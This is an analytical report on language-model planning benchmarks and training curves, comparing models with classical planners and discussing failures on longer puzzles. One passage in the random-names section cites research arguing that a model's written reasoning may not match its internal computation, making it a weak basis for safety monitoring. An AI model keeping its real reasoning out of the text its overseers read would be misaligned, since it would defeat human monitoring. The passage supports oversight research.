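With 23 attempts per problem, GPT-4 might have closed the gap with o1-preview. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the Mystery problems when the prompt included a worked example. If all the problems were equally hard and all the attempts independent, at least one of 23 attempts would succeed on about 64% of problems, compared with o1-preview's 53%. The true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, because GPT-4's few successes probably came from the easiest problems. Someone would also need a checker to pick out the valid plan, whereas o1-preview has to choose its own answer. Still, a rise from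 4% to 53% is on its own weak evidence of how much better a model has become at planning if the price per answer also rises more than twentyfold.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their work, describes a case study in which other ways of spending more computation on each answer did as well as o1 at the same price. One such method, LLM-Modulo, comes from Kambhampati's group and runs an ordinary model in a loop with a checker that lets only correct plans through. Before o1 existed, LLM-Modulo had solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

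None of these methods is an efficient way to solve Blocksworld. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds on a plain problem and almost two minutes on one with random strings.

### Eight puzzle families from a planning competition

By 2025 the 600 small problems were too easy to separate the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp built a much harder test, published their first results in November 2025 and revised them in 2026. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight puzzle families from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen them in training. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some take more than 1,000 steps.

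Each model got one attempt per problem and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other puzzle families and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked the answers. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The best, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's satisficing planning track.

| Puzzle family (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
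|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 19 | 28 | 21 | 35 | 34 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 23 | 33 | 41 | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 26 | 25 |
| Miconic: a lift takes passengers to their floors | 45 | 27 | 20 | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Rovers: planetary rovers collect samples and send data | 31 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
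| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, then tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 38 | 31 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 16 | 20 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total (360)** | **234** | **157** | **161** | **205** | **233** | **245** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the planner Scorpion Maidu. It solved 45 more across four families and 34 fewer across the other four. The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204 problems. Using the best of the three planners for each family would have solved 253 problems, slightly more than any language model did.

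The models did best in problem families with repetitive solutions. In Spanner, for example, the worker walks a one-way route to the gate and must pick up every spanner on the way. Once a model identifies this strategy, solving even a very large problem mostly requires repeating the same few actions. Spanner can be hard for classical planners because their heuristics don't penalize leaving a spanner behind.

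Blocksworld has a similar shortcut. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement from scratch. This always works and needs almost no search. With hundreds of blocks, the hard part is carrying out the procedure without losing track, which is closer to execution than to planning. The same is true of Miconic, where the lift can deliver passengers one at a time. GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps.

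Sokoban has dead ends, and no simple method solves it at every size. The best models solved 15 of its 45 problems, compared with 22 for the planner Scorpion Maidu. So the headline result, that language models now rival the best planners, depends a lot on puzzles that do have such a method.

The comparison also does not account for computing resources. The planners run on a single processor core and typically finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips.

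### The same problems with random names

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. The table lists all seven models in order of release, including the two ordinary ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1.

| Model | Release | Kind | Standard names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | reasoning | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | ordinary | 20 | 0 |
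| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | reasoning | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | reasoning | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | reasoning | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | reasoning | 245 | 231 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer planning problems when the names in them changed, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. The newest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore depends much less on familiar words than the earliest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did.

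When the problems were disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer in the four families it often recognised (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and seven fewer in the four it never recognised. Recognition therefore seems to have helped little.

That argument works only if the model's written reasoning reveals what it recognised. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that although the text a model writes before its answer improves the answer, it shouldn't be read as a record of the model's thinking. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, adds that relying on such text for safety monitoring seems unwise until there is better evidence that it matches the computation inside the model. A model could in principle exploit the structure of Miconic without writing the word "lift". The drop in scores is firmer evidence than the reasoning text because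 no one has to interpret what the model wrote.

### Was the arrival of reasoning models a break?

The GPT series' jump from 20 solved problems to 205 is a poor guide to the speed of progress, because only the last model in the series is a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, came out three months before GPT-4.1 and solved nearly eight times as many problems.

Ordinary models had still not got very far by April 2025, more than half a year after o1. GPT-4.1, released that month, solved 20 problems with meaningful names and none without them. Ordinary models and reasoning models such as o1 existed side by side, and the large gap in scores is between these two groups.

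Progress looks much steadier among the reasoning models. Each of the five scored higher than the one released before it on both versions of the test. The largest gain was 44 problems with standard names and 51 with random strings. The Gemini models give the cleanest comparison, since all three are reasoning models from one company. They solved 161, 233 and then 245 problems. The first gain requires the error rate per step to fall by a little under half, and the second by about an eighth, on the same assumptions that gave a fivefold fall between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

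The comparison covers only five models, and the date of one is doubtful. Corrêa and colleagues accessed DeepSeek's model under the name "deepseek-reasoner", which DeepSeek has reassigned to newer versions several times, so they may have tested a later model than the R1 of January 2025. The small gain from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro does not prove that progress is slowing, because the two models came out only three months apart and the problems that remain unsolved are probably among the hardest in the set.

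Total scores rose smoothly, but scores on some kinds of problem changed abruptly. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 45 Floortile problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 26, which accounts for almost a third of the total gain between those two models. Both solved 41 problems in Childsnack. Scores on Obfuscated Blocksworld were even more erratic, with the five reasoning models solving 3, 25, 12, 39 and 31 problems in order of release. Some of this variation is chance, because each model attempted each problem only once. Even so, someone forecasting one particular kind of planning would have had much less regular scores to work from than the total suggests.

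It remains unclear how well the first reasoning models would have done on the harder test. Nobody has published scores for o1 on these 360 problems, or for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original 600, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. But o1-preview failed three quarters of the larger Blocksworld problems that took 20 to 40 steps, so it would probably have solved few of the bigger problems in a set that goes up to 477 blocks. If so, reasoning models may have started not far above GPT-4.1 on the harder test and then improved quickly to R1's level.

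On that reading, the size of the break in September 2024 depends heavily on the test. The difficulty of PlanBench's problems happened to fall between what ordinary models could solve and what o1-preview could, so nearly the whole difference appeared at once. All-or-nothing scoring sharpens the contrast. A test of 30-step puzzles would have shown a modest gain from o1-preview and larger gains later.

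The improvement was still a break from the earlier trend. Someone extrapolating from OpenAI's scores in the summer of 2024 would have expected the next model to solve about 40% of the plain problems and roughly none of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. The gain could not have been predicted from the scores of ordinary models, because it came from a new training method and much longer answers. Whether it counts against DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity depends on how much computation the new training used, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

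Kambhampati explains the change by when plans are checked. According to the summary of an interview in Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*, he and his hosts discussed how o1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved the verifier "from inference into post-training". In LLM-Modulo, a checker tests each plan while the model is being used. In reinforcement learning, a checker can instead score the model's attempts during training, and the finished model then works without it. This makes the jump look less mysterious, because ordinary models with a checker could already solve most small Blocksworld problems, and the new training built some of that benefit into the model.

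The gain also may not extend to planning in general. The interview discusses whether this kind of training teaches a model to reason or gives it a store of solved cases to retrieve, and how little outsiders know about the training data. Planning puzzles are easy to generate and check automatically, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning. If companies trained on thousands of PDDL problems, scores on PDDL tests would rise faster than general planning ability. Tests with fresh problems and random names don't rule this out, because a company could have trained on problems of both kinds. The best evidence would come from puzzles unlike anything in the training data, but only the companies know which puzzles those are.

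### Models released since

Researchers have tested several newer models on PlanBench, though under looser conditions. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used four of its puzzle sets in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*: Mystery Blocksworld, two about logistics (one of them obfuscated) and one about depots. Without outside help, GPT-5-mini averaged 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75%. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 97% or more on all four. The highest known score on Mystery Blocksworld therefore rose from below 5% to 53% in September 2024, and to 97% little more than a year later.

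GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern. It is newer than the other three models, yet it scored 33% on Mystery Blocksworld and 7% on the obfuscated logistics problems, with an average of 28%. OpenAI's newer and larger model is unlikely to plan so much worse than GPT-5-mini. More likely, GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, which is the default when a program calls some of OpenAI's recent models. If so, its score belongs with those of the ordinary models, which would then have improved too, from under 5% on Mystery Blocksworld in 2024 to 33%.

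These figures are less reliable than those of Corrêa and colleagues. Each is an average over three runs of 50 problems, and GPT-5-mini, rather than a program such as VAL, checked whether a plan matched the reference answer. When La Malfa and colleagues had it check the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores for a single puzzle set varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. This variation is far too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it is larger than most differences between neighbouring models.

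The study mainly tested a different arrangement, in which the language model translates the problem into PDDL and a classical planner solves it. With this help, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets and 90% in the fourth. A language model with access to a planner may therefore be far more capable than its unaided score suggests on any task that someone can write in PDDL. The unaided score matters more for tasks that nobody knows how to formalise.

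The newest results come from *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026), which tested seven models on 4 × 4 sliding puzzles with numbered tiles and one empty cell. Most boards also had one to three blocked cells. The models had to write the whole solution in one answer, without tools. The main set has 320 boards whose shortest solutions take 10 to 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

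| Model | Plans that reach the goal | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% |

The three strongest models made no mistakes in 960 attempts each, and none in another 240 attempts at puzzles that need 50 or 60 moves, so their coverage scores are now identical. Their scores in the right-hand column still differ and leave room for improvement. The prompt asked for a shortest plan, and even Astra found one only about a quarter of the time. On average, its solutions to the main set were 8 moves longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues also note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be as short as possible.

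The perfect scores come from a fairly easy kind of puzzle. Cheng and Ling needed to know the exact length of each board's shortest solution, so they kept only boards that can be solved by moving a tile closer to its final place at every step. These puzzles never require the player to undo progress, whereas the Sussman anomaly seems to.

The weaker models rarely made illegal moves. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 46 plans with an illegal move and 338 legal plans that didn't reach the goal. Even small models can mostly predict what each move does, but they fail to arrange the moves into a solution.

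Models still know the rules less well in less familiar settings. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tested the separate skills that planning depends on, such as working out which actions are possible in a given state. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%, including reasoning models. Models can score this low and still produce valid plans of several hundred steps, because a planner needs only one suitable action at a time, whereas a complete list of possible actions is wrong if it misses any. But a model that tends to overlook certain actions will do worse on problems where one of them is the right choice.

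## Experiments that vary the length and difficulty of the puzzle

Other experiments test a single model on increasingly long or difficult puzzles. They show the length or difficulty at which its success rate drops, but not how planning ability grows over time.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known experiment is from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which gave models four puzzles, each at increasing sizes. The models made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

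| Puzzle | Moves needed | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi: move N disks to another peg, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 | collapse began at 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping: swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one gap | (N + 1)² − 1 | by 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing: ferry N actors and their N agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for N = 3 | mostly from 3 pairs |
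| Blocks World: merge two stacks of blocks into one, in a given order | roughly proportional to N | DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% with 4 blocks and none with 30 |

The main comparison used two matched pairs, each comparing answers written with and without thinking first. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), a single model that can answer either way. The other was DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and V3, which also differ in training. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens.

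On the smallest puzzles, the models did as well or better without thinking, and used fewer tokens. Thinking clearly helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, every model scored zero with or without thinking, so thinking only increased the puzzle size at which the models failed completely.

The thinking models also kept their advantage on medium puzzles when both models in a pair had the same total number of tokens. The non-thinking models could then make many short attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. This closed the gap on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on medium puzzles, so thinking helped there more than extra attempts did. That makes it less likely that extra attempts alone could have matched o1-preview's gains on PlanBench.

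Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a basic limit on how reasoning scales. But the effect was strong in OpenAI's o3-mini and much weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that it depends on how a company trains its model.

The researchers also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models have trouble with execution, since the algorithm specifies every move. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because the algorithm there is a backtracking search. In that search, the model tries possible moves and returns from dead ends, so it still has to find the plan.

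### The dispute over the collapse

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. He blamed the design of the experiment, starting with output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for a Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, but argues that they chose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

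Apple's simulator showed that the models made wrong moves, rather than listing correct moves and stopping early. With ten disks, the puzzle takes 1,023 moves, and the first mistake typically came within the first hundred or so.

Lawsen's second criticism was right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Apple had counted models as failing these puzzles. Apple dropped them from the revised paper and noted that models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

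Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the procedure, but it is weak evidence that they can find a plan, because the program is a textbook exercise.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a partial replication, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten trials for each puzzle size. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled with four or more disks, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing.

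In River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easier, because one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, and these have few valid solutions. The model had little trouble when the boat held two, as in Apple's three-pair puzzle, so the limit Apple found on that puzzle probably lasted only a few months.

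Much of the Tower of Hanoi collapse can be explained by the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each extra disk. A model with a constant 99.5% accuracy per move would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles, 53% with seven disks, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and 0.6% with ten. Plotted against the number of disks, its success rate would appear to drop abruptly.

DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle in 18.2% of attempts with eight disks, but its success rate collapsed with nine. If its error rate had stayed constant, it would have succeeded in about 3% of attempts with nine disks, and more than 40% of 25-attempt batches would have contained no successes.

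One of Apple's observations doesn't fit this account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but sometimes made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both puzzles.

### Blocks World under the same criticisms

Neither long answers nor impossible puzzles can explain the failures in Blocks World. Apple's version allows only three stacks, so a model can't spread all the blocks out on the table the way Gemini often did in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

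In the four-block puzzle, B starts on A, D starts on C, and the third position is empty. The goal is a single stack where A and B began, with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. The shortest solution takes seven moves, each carrying one block from stack to stack:

1. Move B onto D.
2. Move A to the empty position.
3. Move B onto A.
4. Move D to the goal position, which is now empty.
5. Stack B, C and A on top of it, one at a time.

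The same method works at every size and takes 2N − 1 moves for N blocks. A 30-block puzzle therefore needs at most 59 moves, or about 600 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, which is a tiny part of the allowance.

DeepSeek-R1 solved the four-block puzzle in 44.1% of attempts. The solution takes only seven moves, so careless execution is unlikely to be the main problem. More likely, R1 often failed to find the plan, which starts by putting B on top of D even though D has to go into place first. This makes Blocks World better evidence of a planning weakness than Tower of Hanoi.

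One of Lawsen's criticisms does apply here. The original prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, which is NP-hard to find in general. The simulator accepted any valid solution, so some models may have wasted effort on a harder task than the one Apple scored. The revised paper prints a prompt without that request but doesn't mention the issue in its replies to critics. The request is a weak explanation for failures with four blocks, because a person can find the shortest solution to a puzzle that small by hand.

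Neither reply reran this puzzle. Lawsen asked for a program only for Tower of Hanoi, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues left Blocks World out.

### Is there a limit at 20 to 30 moves?

Two studies from 2026 report that models begin to fail at much shorter lengths. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) simplifies Sokoban so that the player has almost nothing to decide. The player stands at one end of a corridor one square wide, the goal is at the other end, and a single box is in between. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction.

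DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B all became less accurate once the solution took more than about 25 moves. The researchers conclude that models are limited in how far ahead they can plan, but they also give a simpler explanation, that the models miscount the squares in the corridor. The prompt shows the corridor as a row of identical symbols, and an answer that is one move too long or too short counts as wrong.

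A further experiment supports the simpler explanation. GPT-5-mini wrote the puzzle in PDDL and called a classical planner to solve it, which should have compensated for any weakness in the model's own planning. Its results improved only modestly, because it often described the wrong corridor and the planner then solved the wrong puzzle.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a similar limit and argue that it comes from the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In their main puzzle, a model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping adjacent items. They tested twelve models released between 2024 and late 2025 and recorded the number of swaps at which each model's success rate fell to 50%.

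| Model | Release | 50% horizon (swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | September 2024 | 19 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | September 2024 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 29 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 31 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 27 |

They explain the limit with an error rate that rises as the solution gets longer:

ε(*d*) = ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*

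Here *d* is the number of steps so far, ε₀ is the error rate at the start, and γ/*L* is how much the error rate grows with each step. With the values fitted to GPT-4o, the error rate is about 2% at the start and 4% by step 22. The share of puzzles solved therefore declines gradually as the number of swaps increases. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that need ten swaps, 34% of those that need 30, and fewer than 10% of those that need more than 50.

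Guo and colleagues tried several ways of raising the limit. On puzzles of more than 20 swaps, asking a model to reason for longer added about one percentage point to its score. Telling it the length of the shortest solution added 4 to 7 points, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions added 0.9 points. Giving the models a search program helped far more, raising scores from 17–42% to 76–94%.

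These results only weakly support a built-in ceiling. The training experiment used one small model, and the reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their true planning horizons may be longer. The puzzle also mostly tests bookkeeping, since bubble sort, a textbook method, solves every instance in the fewest possible swaps.

Newer models, which are also transformers as far as outsiders know, have gone well past 30 steps on other tasks, including running sums, Miconic and sliding puzzles. The limits found in the two studies therefore apply to particular models and tasks, although neither study tested a model from 2026.

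### The skills that make up planning

Kokel and colleagues wrote 1,040 questions for ACPBench Hard to find the source of failures. The questions cover eight skills and 13 puzzle families. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Skill | GPT-4o | o1-preview | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State what an action changes | 78 | 89 | 76 | 77 |
| Choose an action that brings the goal closer | 55 | 80 | 47 | 36 |
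| Name a fact that can never become true | 32 | 66 | 32 | 24 |
| Name a fact that every plan must make true on the way | 29 | 56 | 12 | 20 |
| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | 54 | 46 | 65 | 52 |
| List every action that is possible now | 25 | 44 | 21 | 5 |
| Find the first impossible action in a plan | 62 | 26 | 56 | 53 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 1 | 12 | 5 | 1 |

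R1 did worse than V3 on six of the eight skills, but this is weak evidence that thinking doesn't help, because Kokel and colleagues capped answers at 1,000 tokens and R1 probably often ran out before it reached an answer. o1-preview's score of 26% at finding the first impossible action is also misleading, because 86% of its wrong answers were off by just one position.

Even allowing for these problems, the skills differ greatly in difficulty. o1-preview could usually say what an action does, but it seldom identified an action that can never become possible. Recognising what is impossible helps a planner avoid dead ends and notice when a problem has no solution, another task on which o1-preview did poorly.

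Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran the same questions on newer open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They then looked for the statistical model that best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best one has two separate abilities and multiplies them:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Each θ is a model's ability, each *b* is a question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The first ability covers single actions and their effects, and the second covers what is reachable and what every plan must pass through. Because the formula multiplies the two, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.

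Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second. If this also held for writing whole plans, the second ability would limit success, which could stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once that ability improved. But the result may apply only to small models. In the earlier test, o1-preview scored roughly twice as high as GPT-4o at naming unreachable facts and necessary intermediate ones, so the second ability can improve.

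### Finding the shortest plan

Google DeepMind tested a much newer model, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), on large Blocksworld puzzles where it had to find particular blocks in many towers and build a new tower from them. In the main version of this test in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, each tower contains one of the wanted blocks, and the shortest plan has a known length:

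*C* = Σ 2 × depth(*b*) + 2(*k* − 1)

Here depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of wanted block *b*, and *k* is the number of wanted blocks. Each covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and each wanted block after the first takes two actions to stack.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some puzzles with more than 100 wanted blocks. LAMA, a classical planner, began to fail or produce increasingly wasteful plans at about 25 wanted blocks. A second planner, which guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the puzzles within its 60-second limit.

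Those results make Gemini look better at search than it probably is. The formula works because the wanted blocks don't get in each other's way, so a model can follow a fixed procedure without searching. Gemini found valid plans for about 58% of the puzzles and shortest plans for 21%. When the researchers put two wanted blocks in each tower, it still found valid plans for about 58%, but shortest plans for only 10%. Its valid plans for these puzzles were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

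Accuracy also fell more sharply on these puzzles than on most. When DeepMind rewrote them as abstract graphs, without any words about blocks or stacking, Gemini began to fail occasionally at about 90 wanted blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. Compounding errors can't easily explain a drop over such a narrow range. A constant error rate that gave a 50% chance of success at 120 blocks would still give about 42% at 150, and only 71% at 60.

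*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) looks for sudden drops in success as a model has to keep track of more things at once. Its rules allowed a puzzle to be used to confirm the effect only if both models' success dropped by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring sizes. A drop in that puzzle is therefore weak evidence of how common such drops are.

### The same model with more thinking

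*HeroBench* (2025) tests whether models can write a complete plan for tasks in a virtual world. It found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored much higher than base models, though scores still fell as tasks became longer and more interdependent.

Changing only the reasoning setting of a single model isolates the effect of thinking more cleanly. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold counters, and each step removes counters from some places and adds them to others. A step is possible only if enough counters are present, much as an action in a plan is possible only if its preconditions hold.

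The table gives scores on the hardest of three levels. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Medium effort | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 28.0% | 34.4% |

With more thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol went from barely better than guessing to more than three-quarters correct. On the easiest level, the same change raised its score only from 82.7% to 96.4%. Claude Opus 5 gained nothing from the highest setting, and Grok 4.6 gained little from either increase. These settings measure computation only roughly, because different companies' models can use very different numbers of tokens at "high".

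Models in this test predict what a system can do, but don't write out plans. Of the six tasks, the closest to planning is finding the smallest number of steps that will put enough counters in a chosen place. This was also the only task where longer reasoning was clearly associated with correct answers after Koussios and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and questions.

They also made the nets gradually larger while keeping GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort. Its accuracy mostly declined smoothly and did not collapse at any single size.

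### When the limit moves

How suddenly models begin to solve a fixed test depends on how steeply accuracy falls as puzzles get longer and how much the length they can handle grows with each generation. If a model is equally likely to make an error at every step, and the length models can handle doubles with each generation, they take four or five generations to go from failing most puzzles of a given length to solving most of them.

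If success fell off as it did for Gemini on the graph puzzles, the change would be much quicker. The range from 90 to 150 blocks is less than one doubling, so a test made up of 150-block puzzles could go from almost no successes to almost all in a single generation, even though the limit had kept moving at the same steady rate.

The puzzle size at which a model succeeds half the time is thus a better guide to progress than its score on any one size. To track it, researchers would need to test each new model on the same kind of puzzle with the same allowance for thinking. Changing the allowance can move a score as much as switching to a new model does. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on the hardest Petri nets without any change to the model.

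## What happens to planning ability during training

A training curve follows a single model as it learns, which avoids the difficulties of comparing successive releases. The curves from reinforcement learning are the most useful because most of the gains on planning puzzles came during that stage.

### How reinforcement learning on checkable problems works

Each training step has four parts:

1. The software picks a batch of problems, such as Blocksworld puzzles.
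2. The model attempts each problem several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checker scores every attempt, usually 1 for a valid answer and 0 for anything else.
4. The software adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write the weight of an attempt with score *r* as

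*w* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Suppose 2 of 16 plans are valid. Each valid plan then has a weight of 2.65 and each invalid one −0.38, so the training pushes strongly towards the two successes and weakly away from the fourteen failures. Every token in an attempt shares the same weight, because the score doesn't identify the move that went wrong. The ten-step detour in the Sussman anomaly also earns as much as the six-step plan.

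If all 16 plans fail, every score equals the mean, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues use 48 problems per step with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts in all. If every problem is equally hard, the success rate determines how much the model has to learn from:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Successes per training step |
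|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 77 |
| 1% | 15% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | one every 130 steps |

Each success makes later successes slightly more likely, so the model has more to learn from at the next step. Progress therefore tends to start slowly and speed up. It slows again when most attempts succeed, because a group in which every attempt succeeds also has weights of zero.

Researchers can help a model get past the slow start by first training it to imitate example plans. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports that rewards were extremely sparse when reinforcement learning on PDDL problems began directly from a pretrained model, so the researchers began it only after the model had learned to write well-formed plans by imitation. Another option is to give partial credit, for example when a plan gets closer to the goal.

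### Long runs on mathematics

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that wasn't first shown worked solutions, with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). According to Khatri and colleagues, that was 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. If R1 needed a similar amount, its large lead over DeepSeek-V3 on running sums took only a few per cent more training computation.

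That is a jump relative to total computation, which hardly changed, but it may not be one relative to the computation spent on reinforcement learning, which had grown from very little. Computation spent on reinforcement learning then grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Khatri and colleagues studied how results change within a run. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours, and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems they had held back. An S-shaped curve described the results:

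*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)ᴮ)

Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed, *R*₀ is the starting share, *A* is the ceiling and *C* is the computation used so far. *C*mid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much computation if *B* is 1, and 9 times as much if *B* is 2. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it predicted the second half closely.

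This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can be smooth and predictable, but the researchers excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where a sudden start would appear, because including them made the fits less stable. The curve also averages over 1,000 problems of varying difficulty, so it could look smooth even if the model abruptly became able to solve different kinds of problem at different times.

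Small changes in method moved the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, reports that a larger model in the same study matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. Two models could therefore differ widely in ability at release even if each improved smoothly during training.

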